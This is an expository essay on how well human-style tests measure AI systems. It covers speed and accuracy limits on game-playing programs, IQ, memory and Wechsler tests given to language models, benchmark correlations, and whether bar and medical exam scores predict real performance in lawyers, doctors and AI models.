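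Giving OpenAI Five human reaction times would have removed only one of its advantages over the professional team it beat. Vinyals and colleagues point out that it did not have to view the game through a camera, that its developers had simplified some rules, and that ready-made code handled parts of play.

### Fairness to opponents or quality of decisions

People disagree about what human limits are for. Players mostly want a fair match, while researchers may want to isolate the quality of a program's decisions. The same limits don't always do both. A match can be fair if each side's advantages offset the other's, so a Capture the Flag player might accept that the programs aim better at close range because people see better at long range. But this doesn't help a researcher isolate decision quality, because the programs could still be winning through aim.

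A limit can be unfair and still informative. The 10% cap on AlphaStar would be far too severe for a fair match, but if the program still won under it, speed could not explain the wins. Researchers also learn more from testing several caps than from testing one, whereas a match needs a single set of rules that both sides accept.

Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no general agreement on what makes a real-time match between a person and a computer fair. They chose AlphaStar's limits with advice from professional players and Blizzard. TLO approved the limits and thought that AlphaStar's control was excellent but theoretically achievable by a person. His approval was not independent, because he was by then part of the team and an author of the paper.

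Another professional who advised the team, Diego Schwimer, described AlphaStar as having the reflexes and speed of the best professionals. That may be fair in a match against one of them, but most of AlphaStar's online opponents were not among the best professionals and were probably slower. AlphaStar could have beaten many of them through speed while staying within human limits.

The former semi-professional who replied to Korzekwa argues against separating speed from decisions. People lose to a strong program at speed chess because it finds good moves sooner, not because it moves the pieces faster. Good StarCraft players likewise spend years learning to find the right action quickly. On this view, a strict action cap removes some of the skill the game is supposed to test.

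This is a good objection if the criterion is winning at StarCraft. It also applies to driving, where a correct decision may be useless if it comes a second late. The objection is weaker when people treat a StarCraft win as evidence of long-term planning, because a program that wins every battle through fast control may hardly need a plan. So whether speed counts as part of the skill depends on what the result is meant to predict.

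In November 2025 Elon Musk suggested that Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, should play the world champions T1 at League of Legends, another team game, in 2026. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* reports that he set two conditions. Grok would watch the monitor through a camera, with eyesight no better than a normal human's, and it would not react or click faster than a human.

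T1 accepted. Its star player, Faker, said in December 2025 that he believed his team could win, according to Outlook Respawn. There seems to be no public report that the match has taken place.

The camera would be a stricter condition than most game-playing programs have had. But "no faster than human" still needs a specific number. A cap based on how fast StarCraft professionals spam commands, for instance, would give a program a large advantage in fights. The conditions also don't mention accuracy, which made a clear difference in Capture the Flag, so a win by Grok could still be due to perfect clicking.

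### What a cap leaves out

No single cap reproduces all the limits of the human hand and eye. A cap on actions, for example, counts them all equally, although some are much harder for people. AlphaStar could perform precise, completely different actions one after another. It still selected units directly, without control groups, and could target places outside the camera view more accurately than people can.

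AlphaStar also received information about the game in a different form than a person does. It was given a list of units with exact figures, including some that people have to remember or work out, such as how long a visible enemy unit must wait before it can attack again. Vinyals and colleagues say that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit its extra abilities in selecting and targeting, because its training kept it close to human play. Their evidence is TLO's impression, but an experiment that removed those abilities would have been more convincing.

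Human limits depend on each other, but researchers usually impose them separately. People trade speed against accuracy, while a program with separate caps on speed and accuracy can reach both caps at once. Testing the caps one at a time can also mislead. If a program can win through either speed or accuracy, reducing only one may hardly affect its results, so each will seem unimportant. Jaderberg and colleagues reduced accuracy and speed in separate tests, so the effect of limiting both to human levels at once remains unknown. They expect it to remain very difficult to put people and machines on an equal footing in action games.

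None of these experiments limited practice, either. A cap affects how a program plays a match, but the program's decisions may depend on more experience than any person could have. The Capture the Flag programs trained for about 450,000 five-minute games, or 37,500 hours. A person playing eight hours a day would need almost 13 years to play as many.

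## Intelligence and memory tests given to AI models

A match of StarCraft requires many abilities at once, whereas psychologists design intelligence and memory tests to measure a few of them. Computers have long been able to do well on such tests. In *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, Sanghi and Dowe (2003) gave twelve IQ tests to a program of about 960 lines. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5 and averaged 96, compared with a human average of about 100. It scored above 100 on eight of the tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) report in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester.

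The program used keywords to recognise the type of question, then applied a rule written for that type. For a series such as 3, 5, 9, 17, 33, it tried a few common patterns until one fitted (here the gaps double, so the next number is 65). If a question asked which two letters complete *ma*, *fa* and *chara*, it could search a list of 25,143 words until it found *de*. Nobody can go through that many words during a test, so a person who finds the answer quickly probably has a good command of the language, whereas the program needed only the list.

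The average of 96 somewhat overstates the program's performance. Sanghi and Dowe retyped most of the questions in a format it could process. For types of question it could not handle at all, such as pictures, they gave it the average score from guessing. It also struggled with general knowledge and language, which probably explains its lowest scores. Still, it came close to the human average without any ability beyond the test, and a small change in a question's wording could make it fail.

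The program also did well on the C-test, the letter-series test whose difficulty comes from the complexity of the underlying rule. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it could score slightly better than people and solved some of the complex series. A special-purpose program can therefore pass a test even when the test's difficulty is calculated without reference to people.

Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* that human intelligence tests assume the test-taker is not just a collection of algorithms for answering common IQ questions. This is true of every person but not of every machine. It is harder to tell whether it is true of language models, because nobody wrote rules for them to answer IQ questions and they can do many other things. However, their training text may contain similar questions, and Chen (2026) notes in *On the universal definition of intelligence*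 that the volume of that text makes this very hard to check.

### Digit span and n-back

Language models repeat digits far better than people do. *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested six openly available models on lists of up to 50 digits, and all six were nearly perfect. When the models had to reverse the list, the smaller ones became less accurate beyond 15 to 20 digits, while people can reverse about five on average. The backward test is also more informative than the forward test in people, but the reason may be simpler for these models, since they all reached the ceiling of the forward test and only the backward test could distinguish them.

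Models have found the n-back task harder. It requires matching each letter with the one *n* places earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (2023) put ChatGPT's limit at about three items, apparently much like a person's. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) reports that weak models' errors fitted a different version of the task, as if the models were comparing each letter with the wrong earlier one. GPT-3.5, the model tested in the 2023 paper, tended to start correctly and drift to another version as its errors accumulated. Its low score was therefore partly due to a failure to keep to the instructions, which the test is not meant to measure.

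The strongest models no longer have trouble with *n*-back, at least when *n* is small. Wang and colleagues included 1-back, 2-back and 3-back among ten memory tasks, and models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were close to perfect on all ten. Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory made little difference on most tasks. The researchers then let the model store only four short notes and made it answer from those alone, much as DeepMind had capped AlphaStar's actions. Its scores on digit span and *n*-back became much more like people's, although it did not always forget the same things. This supports the view that the models' near-perfect scores came from having the whole list available, but it doesn't show that a model's digit span under the limit would predict how well it reasons.

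### Wechsler scores

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults, combines short subtests into indexes, each with a human mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave adapted versions of the test to six models that are now old, and clinical psychologists scored the answers. The table shows three of the six models.

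| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 136 | 150 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 114 | 139 | 50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 145 | 145 | 81 |

GPT-4 Turbo's working memory score was above the 99.9th percentile, and its perceptual score was below the 0.1th. A person's scores are rarely far apart, because the indexes correlate. If two indexes have a correlation of 0.6, the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 13 points, so a gap of 100 points would be more than seven standard deviations. The results omit a fourth index, processing speed, because its subtests require the test-taker to draw or mark things by hand.

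In people, working memory scores help predict perceptual reasoning. These six models show no sign of that relationship, with a correlation of about −0.04 between the two indexes. However, six models are very few, and most were near the top of one index or the bottom of the other, so the true relationship could be quite different.

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues then wrote harder tests of the same kinds and gave them to successive versions of Google's Gemini. The memory sequences had up to 1,600 items, compared with eight or nine in the Wechsler test. All the questions were multiple choice, and the table shows the percentage answered correctly.

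| Test | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro | 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a sequence | 67 | 72 | 100 | 100 |
| Reversing a sequence | 39 | 56 | 89 | 100 |
| Algebra described in words | 46 | 62 | 90 | 97 |
| Algebra shown in pictures | 31 | 28 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing a pattern | 29 | 36 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what a picture lacks | 53 | 55 | 63 | 80 |

In both algebra tests, the test-taker uses the same kind of mathematics to work out which shapes will balance a scale. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored more than twice as high when the scales were described in words, so its difficulty was largely in interpreting the pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that the models' architecture causes this weakness, but say a lack of suitable training images could also explain it. In the latest results, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97% on both versions, which makes a fixed architectural limit less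 likely, at least for algebra. Scores on the other two picture tests are still lower. The researchers report no human scores on the new tests, so it is unclear how a score of 80% would compare with people's scores.

The vocabulary test's 184 words became steadily rarer, which should make them harder for people, but the models did about equally well throughout. Even Gemini 1.5 Flash got 96% right. Large models have all been trained on so much text that knowing rare words hardly distinguishes one from another.

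### One item from Raven's matrices

In people, matrix problems are among the best single indicators of general intelligence. In *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, Yang and Kunda (2023) explain that scores on Raven's test correlate highly with those on other common intelligence tests. John Raven developed the test in the 1930s for a study that tested families at home, at school and at work. Some participants could not read and many workplaces were too noisy for spoken questions, so he used figures. This kept reading ability from limiting people's scores. The language models of 2024 could read well but had trouble with images, so the figures limited their scores.

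A typical item is a three-by-three grid with the bottom right cell empty. Suppose each of the other cells contains one, two or three copies of a figure. Along each row, the number of copies rises by one, and each shape (circle, square or triangle) and each colour (white, grey or black) appears in only one cell. If the bottom row begins with one white square and two black circles, the missing cell must contain three grey triangles. The test-taker chooses from eight options, and a wrong option may break only one rule, as three black triangles would.

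To solve an item with one rule, a person has to notice the rule and find the option that fits. With three rules, the person has to remember the number and the shape while working out the shade, then check each option against all three, and can easily forget one. In 1990 the psychologist Patricia Carpenter and her colleagues concluded that people's scores differ largely because some are better at finding abstract rules and at keeping track of many goals in working memory. This agrees with the experiment in which Hagemann's team overloaded people's working memory.

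A conventional program can store every rule it finds without losing any. If each feature could follow any of five rules, checking three features separately takes at most 15 tests, and a fourth feature adds at most five more. Even trying every combination takes only 125 tests for three features and 625 for four. The extra rules that overload a person therefore add almost no difficulty for the program. The hard part for it is turning an image into a list of features, which people do at a glance. Extra rules may make a problem harder for a language model, as they do for a person, because each one is another chance to make a mistake, but the model's errors need not come from the same limit.

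Burden points out that computer models were beating most people on Raven's test in the 1990s, although programmers had first translated the pictures into a form the models could process. He argues that success on the test indicates fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, only among people. The correlation was found in people and probably depends on their very similar minds and shared evolutionary history. One can easily imagine a system that solves every matrix but fails at everything else. It would not have high fluid intelligence, so the test cannot be a valid measure of fluid intelligence for all possible minds.

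Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give examples showing that how strongly a test correlates with general intelligence in people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. The 2003 program did well at completing series, which correlates strongly with general intelligence, so machines' success is not limited to the tests that correlate least with it, such as simple arithmetic. Reading distorted letters presumably correlates very little with general intelligence, since people do it without thinking, yet websites long used such letters to keep programs out.

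These arguments show that the correlation can fail in machines. They don't establish whether it fails among the models people use, because that requires data from those models and can't be settled by imagining a system that only solves matrix puzzles.

### The general factor among models

Across many models, scores on different benchmarks are strongly correlated. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) summarises two early studies. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.56 between tasks. They needed three factors to describe the scores, but the factors were correlated with each other. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 and a single general factor.

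Later studies also found a single general factor in benchmark scores. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) did so with the benchmarks of a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, and one factor accounted for 75% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one factor accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks.

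These figures are higher than the 40 to 60 per cent typical of human intelligence tests, but this doesn't make the models' intelligence more general than ours. The percentage depends on which tests researchers include, and popular AI benchmarks resemble each other more than a vocabulary test resembles a puzzle-assembly test. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats the result as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, however, reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming benchmark and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

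The general factor is also compatible with the uneven Wechsler scores, because a correlation does not depend on how high the scores are. If every model scored exactly 80 points lower on perceptual reasoning than on vocabulary, the correlation between the two would be 1, even though each model's profile would be very strange for a person.

Model size could produce much of this factor without any human-like ability. In the study by Burnell and colleagues, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. If two benchmarks each correlated with size to that degree and nothing else connected them, their correlation with each other would be 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is not far below the average correlation that the study found.

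Training data and effort could work in the same way. A well-funded developer usually gives a model more text, more computing power and more practice at reasoning, coding and mathematics. Newer models benefit from several of these improvements at once. The Gemini results show this within one family of models, where almost every score in the table rises from each version to the next. Correlations across these versions would show a strong general factor, but it could simply reflect how recent each version is.

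A factor that comes from size can still help to predict scores, but it is less useful for comparing models of similar size. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73 overall and each has a correlation of 0.7 with size, the correlation among models of the same size falls to about 0.47. It could fall further if those models also had similar training. People choosing between the leading models are making this kind of comparison, so a high correlation across 156 models may overstate how well one benchmark predicts another for the models they are considering.

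The correlations are evidence against the strongest objection to testing, that a model's score on one test gives no information about its score on any other. They don't show that the factor is the same one found in people. They also don't show whether the benchmarks predict useful work, because a benchmark is rarely the work it is meant to predict.

### Limits that belong to machines

Machines can have bottlenecks that trouble people much less, and a test that involves one of them may be informative about machines. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how well 18 language models keep a running score. In one example, Leo has 15 points, receives two from Carol, loses two, then loses three, and ends with 12. The models saw the whole list of changes and had to give only the final number, with almost no room to write out the steps.

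The models got 84.9% of single sums right, but only 31.7% of problems with three to seven changes and 0.8% of those with 100. When the researchers asked for written steps and gave the models room to write them, accuracy on the shorter problems rose to 88.0%. A person with a pencil could also write out each step, and with enough patience could follow all 100 changes.

Some of the failures were due more to the test's rules than to memory. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 on the shorter problems because it started to explain its answers and ran out of space every time. With more room, it got all 60 right. GPT-5.2 scored 56 out of 60 even under the strict rules, but only 21 out of 140 on the longer lists. A score on this test therefore describes how a model performs under particular conditions, whereas most users would let it write out the steps.

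Hou and colleagues also checked whether the test predicts models' positions on a public leaderboard for using software tools. The rank correlation was 0.45 for the test and 0.72 for the single sums. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no evidence that the elaborate test predicts tool use better than plain arithmetic does.

Nearly every educated adult can subtract three from fifteen, so a test of such sums would do little to predict which of them could do a complicated job. The models' scores on the arithmetic test ranged from 13 out of 90 to a perfect 90, and those with higher scores were usually better at using tools. An indicator can therefore be useful for models even if it is almost worthless for people. The test has a ceiling for models too, since it cannot rank the eight of the 18 that got every sum right.

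Some limits of language models look similar to human ones. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) tested 15 mostly older models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, on the n-back task. Their median sensitivity, a measure of how reliably they told matches from non-matches (0 is guessing), fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.52 at 6-back. As in people, most errors involved lures, letters that repeat a recent one at the wrong distance. At 2-back, the models wrongly accepted 79% of lures next to the correct position, compared with 4% of other non-matching letters.

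These models cannot have forgotten the letters, because the whole series remains available to them. Gong found that a simple classifier could tell from their internal activity whether a repeated letter was a true match or a lure. At 2-back, it correctly identified about 95% of the lures that the models had wrongly accepted, so the information was present but had little effect on the models' answers.

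He then tested the cause by intervening in the models. Sharpening their attention hardly helped, but partly erasing the identity of every letter except the relevant one improved performance in 42 of 43 cases. In the largest model, it raised sensitivity at 3-back from 1.60 to 3.38. Interference from other letters was evidently limiting these models, and some psychologists explain people's errors in much the same way. The evidence that a similar bottleneck limits people and machines is therefore stronger for n-back than for digit span. Finding out whether models that do well at n-back also reason well would take a separate study, and the newest models would need harder versions than 3-back.

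The models that de Langis's team tested also had trouble ignoring irrelevant information. In one task, the test-taker responds to the middle letter of a string and ignores the rest. When the surrounding letters point to the wrong response, people get about 93 to 96% right, while the models got about 40 to 60%. The researchers caution that the models may simply have had difficulty finding the middle of a string, in which case the task, which tests attention in people, partly tested the models' ability to count.

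### Scoring tasks by their demands

One way to avoid these confusions is to describe what each question requires and then measure how much of it a model can handle. Burden calls this capability-oriented evaluation. A score of 80% on a set of mazes means little unless we know how hard they were. The size of the largest maze a system can reliably solve is a more useful measure, because it stays the same if the examiner adds fifty easy mazes to the test.

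Psychologists use item response theory to place people's abilities and questions' difficulties on a common scale. The difficulties usually depend on who takes the test, and Burden notes that this works badly for AI because there are few systems and they change so quickly that the difficulties would keep changing too. The alternative, used in the C-test, is to derive difficulty from the question itself.

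In *General scales unlock AI evaluation*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built ability profiles for 15 models. They wrote 18 rubrics, each a scale for how much a question demands of one ability, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of a subject. A language model used the rubrics to rate questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers then measured how often each of the 15 models succeeded at each level. A model's profile consists of its ability on every scale, which is roughly the level at which its chance of success falls to one half.

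A simplified example shows how a profile can produce a prediction. Let the chance of meeting one demand be

P = σ(2.2 × (a − d))

where a is the model's ability, d is the level that the question demands, and σ is the same function as in process overlap theory. A model with a reasoning ability of 3 has a 90% chance at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4. Suppose its knowledge of chemistry is also 3, and a question needs level 2 reasoning but level 4 chemistry. If it must meet both demands, and the two chances are independent, it will succeed about 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). Better reasoning could raise this to 10% at most, so chemistry is the binding limit. An overall benchmark score could not have revealed that.

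Zhou and colleagues used a more flexible statistical method to predict success on individual questions from their demand levels. It outperformed two kinds of predictor that used the text of the questions without the rubrics, and its advantage was greatest on tasks and benchmarks that were new to it. Success on these is hard to predict from a benchmark average, which assigns every question in a set the same chance of success and offers little guidance about a new set.

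People wrote the method's rubrics, so a scale may capture what makes a question hard for people and miss what makes it hard for a machine. An error by the model that rates the questions also affects every later step. But researchers should be able to detect a scale that doesn't matter to machines, because their success will not fall as its level rises. Researchers can also add scales for limits that only machines have. An obvious candidate, based on the running-score experiment, is the number of changes a model must track without writing anything down.

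## What exam scores predict in people and in AI models

Licensing exams for doctors and lawyers mainly test knowledge of a large field. The multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, for example, has 200 questions. These can cover only a tiny part of the law, yet people treat a high score as evidence that a candidate knows much of the rest and can use it.

This reasoning relies on a limit of human memory. Suppose that 50,000 facts could come up in an exam and candidates don't know which ones will. Someone who has memorised 5,000 isolated facts can expect to know about 10% of the answers. To reach 80%, they would have to memorise 40,000, which would take five and a half years at 20 a day, even without forgetting any. It is much easier to learn how the facts are connected and use one principle to answer many questions. A high score therefore suggests that a person understands the subject.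 A high score on a medical licensing exam also suggests practical training, because nearly everyone who sits one has spent years in medical school, where students also learn to question and examine patients.

A language model can store far more isolated facts than a person can, so a high exam score does not rule out memorisation the way it does for a person. The model may also have had no practice with patients or clients. Its score still shows that it can answer most questions of the same kind, since the exam is a sample of them. The model may still understand the subject, because learning general patterns is an efficient way to predict text, but finding out whether it does requires evidence beyond the score.

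Phones let people look up facts instead of remembering them too, which is one reason exam halls ban them. In *Nevada’s New Bar Exam Trades Rote Memorization for Real-World Lawyering*, Weatherford (2025) connects Nevada's new licensing exam with a smartphone-era shift from memorising facts to critical thinking. The new system will also require future lawyers to work with clients under supervision.

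### Bar exam scores and lawyers' ratings

The old Nevada bar exam only weakly predicted how effective lawyers were at work. *Putting the Bar to the Test* compared the exam results of 524 recently admitted lawyers with ratings of their effectiveness. The lawyers named supervisors, peers and judges who knew their work, and these people rated them from 1 to 5 on 26 skills. Lawyers who scored one standard deviation higher on the exam received ratings about 0.2 points higher from judges and 0.1 points higher from supervisors, but no higher from peers.

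The exam score alone explained at most 12% of the variance in any group's ratings, so the correlation was no higher than about 0.35. At a correlation of 0.35, the higher scorer of two lawyers is also rated higher about 61% of the time. The part of the exam that looks most like the job, in which candidates performed tasks similar to a practising lawyer's, explained at most 3% of the variance.

The study concluded that the exam does not meaningfully predict effectiveness, but its method probably made the link look weaker than it is. People who never pass do not become lawyers, so the sample left out many of the weakest candidates. If exam scores and skill correlated at 0.5 among all candidates, and only the top-scoring half were licensed, the correlation among licensed lawyers would be about 0.33. The ratings were also a noisy measure of skill, since supervisors, peers and judges agreed only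 modestly.

Some researchers instead test whether exam results predict professional discipline. One study of 7,256 lawyers in Tennessee found that those who passed on their second attempt were twice as likely to face discipline as those who passed on their first. However, only about 0.25% of American lawyers were disciplined in 2019, so discipline does not distinguish good lawyers from average ones.

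Good lawyers can also fail the exam. *Putting the Bar to the Test* describes a small study in which 16 practising lawyers, professionally recognised as "super lawyers", took a simulated version of the multiple-choice part. None would have passed, and those who had practised longest answered the fewest questions correctly. They had no reason to prepare or try hard, but they could evidently do their jobs without remembering everything the exam covers.

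### Medical exam scores and patients' deaths

In medicine, researchers can count patient deaths, which are a more objective criterion than ratings. In *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025) analysed the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) scores of 1,744 doctors and the records of 150,907 patients they treated in Pennsylvania for one of five serious conditions, such as a heart attack or pneumonia.

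After adjustment for differences between patients, doctors and hospitals, a doctor's exam score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds that a patient would die in hospital, with an uncertainty range of 1% to 11%. About 2.7% of the patients died, so this is roughly 1.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. That difference matters across a health system but is of little help in choosing a doctor.

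The effect is small partly because doctors accounted for only about 5% of the variability in patients' risk of dying, so even a perfect exam could predict only a small part of the variability in deaths. Hospitals accounted for another 12%, and most of the rest came from the patients' own condition and from chance. The exam also predicts the doctors' part weakly. The correlation between a doctor's score and effect on patients' survival is only about 0.15, calculated from the figures that Abulela and colleagues report. At that correlation, the higher scorer of two doctors would have the better effect about 55% of the time.

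The organisation that develops the exam carried out both this research and an earlier analysis of the same records, which found a similar 5.5% reduction in the odds of death. In the video *Journal Club* (2024), the Sheriff of Sodium, a critic of medical testing, spends 44 minutes objecting to the earlier analysis.

Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, found a similar link with a different exam. They followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors through 455,120 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had an 8.0% lower seven-day death rate than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter, or about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. They compared doctors in the same hospital, so the difference was not simply due to better hospitals hiring higher scorers.

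The same study also compared the exam with supervisors' ratings of the doctors at the end of their training. These ratings predicted none of the outcomes, even though the supervisors had seen the doctors at work. A weak correlation between exam scores and ratings may therefore reflect poor ratings as well as poor exams. This could explain some of the Nevada results, and why a review cited in *Decoupling the United States Medical Licensing Examinations (USMLEs) From the Medical Curriculum* found hardly any correlation between USMLE scores and supervisors' ratings.

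Exams can also help identify doctors who will get into serious trouble. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* found that British doctors with poor results in postgraduate exams were more likely to face professional sanctions later.

People's exam scores correlate with how well they perform in practice, but among those who pass, the scores are poor predictors of any one person's performance. Even if the correlation were the same for AI models, a high score would be weak evidence that a model would do well in practice.

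### GPT-4's bar exam result

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored in around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam. The legal scholar Eric Martínez later argued that this was too high, because the comparison group apparently included many people who had already failed the exam. He estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 62% of first-time takers overall and about 42% on the essays. Among people who passed, it ranked at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

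Martínez corrected the comparison between GPT-4 and people, but even a correct percentile doesn't measure how well a model would do a lawyer's job. GPT-4 was relatively weak on the essays, where it had to apply the law at length, so its multiple-choice score would have overstated its skill at legal writing. Later models are much stronger, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

Models can have combinations of exam scores that would be extraordinary in a person, as they can on the Wechsler test. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave questions from several exams to 21 models. The small version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, correctly answered 71% of the medical licensing questions but only 23% of the mathematics questions from the SAT, the college admissions test. Hardly anyone who could pass a medical licensing exam would do no better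 than guessing at school mathematics. The medical score is surprisingly high for such a weak model, so leaked questions may have raised it.

The medical and mathematics exam scores are still related, as benchmark scores generally are, with a correlation of about 0.8 across the 21 models. Much of this is due to the two Llama 2 models, which were by far the weakest in mathematics. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.5.

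### Changing the answer options on medical questions

Researchers can test whether a model has understood a question or only recognised the answer by removing the answer it might recognise. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked them all and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68. The researchers then gave six models both versions of these 68 questions and told them to reason step by step.

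| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models' scores fell by 26 to 37 points. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same medical reasoning, so a model that reasons should score the same on both. They take the drop as a sign that the models rely on familiar patterns.

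The altered question requires slightly different reasoning, though. A test-taker can answer the original by picking the option that looks best, even if unsure about the others, but to answer the altered one they have to be confident enough to reject every specific diagnosis or treatment on offer. This would probably lower doctors' scores too, but the researchers did not test any doctors, so we cannot tell how much of the drop is peculiar to models.

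The differences between models are easier to interpret because all the models faced the same change. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models trained to reason at length before answering, lost the least. Llama scored only about 12 points below DeepSeek-R1 on the original questions but 41 points below it on the altered ones, so the ordinary exam score hid a large difference between them. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 68 questions, and all six models are now old.

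### When members of the public consult a model

A model may know the right answer and still fail to help anyone. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this with 1,298 people in Britain for their paper *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose what to do, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Some consulted one of three language models, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

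The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition, both alone and when talking to a participant, and how often it chose the right course of action alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
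| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants' final answers were much worse. Whichever model they used, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Much of the failure came from the interaction between participants and models. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on average when given the full scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later.

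The larger loss came afterwards, when participants often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned. Choosing was difficult because the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only about a third were correct. The conditions participants chose were hardly more likely to be correct.

The models clearly caused other failures. Even with the full scenario, their recommended action was wrong 44% of the time on average. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

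It is harder to say whether the participants or the models were at fault when information was missing. The participants left it out, but patients often don't know which symptoms matter, and doctors learn to ask. Doctors who have passed the licensing exam have almost always had this training too, so in people the exam score accompanies a skill that the written questions hardly test. These models had the exam scores but lacked the skill, or at least did not use it reliably.

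To test whether exam questions predicted the results, the researchers selected 236 MedQA questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios and compared each model's score on them with how well its users did in the matching scenario. The models' scores and their users' performance were largely unrelated. In several cases, a model got more than 80% of the questions right while fewer than 20% of its users answered correctly.

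Language models that played patients did not reproduce the human participants' results. These simulated patients named a relevant condition about 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well in different scenarios.

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the results do not show how well people would do with current models. A newer model may ask better questions and explain its advice more clearly, but a high exam score would not be evidence of that, because even the 2024 models scored high.

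### An AI system that had to ask questions

In October 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI did well at a task much closer to a doctor's work than a written exam is. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. An exam question normally supplies all the facts a candidate needs, but in this study the system and a group of generalist physicians had to find the facts by asking questions and ordering tests in simulated cases.

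On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system made the correct diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was correct 80% of the time and the physicians 47%. The system could clearly do more than answer written questions.

The limits of human memory probably explain part of the gap. The *Journal*'s hard cases include diseases that a generalist may never see, and reference materials help only if the physician has some idea what to look up. A physician who misses these diseases may still be very good at everyday medicine. On the more typical cases, the physicians did better and the gap was 33 points instead of 47. We would expect this if knowledge of rare diseases gave the system some of its lead, although the two sets of cases may differ in other ways. Rare diseases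 are unlikely to be the whole explanation, since a large gap remained even on the typical cases.

The system's results depended on more than knowledge. DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes how a single language model plays five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second chooses up to three tests at a time. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks the reasoning for contradictions.

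The article describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and loose teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve problems, ordered a series of tests and never found the cause. MAI-DxO noted that the patient had had stomach surgery and ate little fruit, ordered a vitamin C test and diagnosed scurvy. GPT-5 surely had the textbook facts about scurvy, but it failed because it settled on an explanation too early. The researchers chose this one example, but it shows that a model that can answer an exam question about a disease can still miss that disease in a case.

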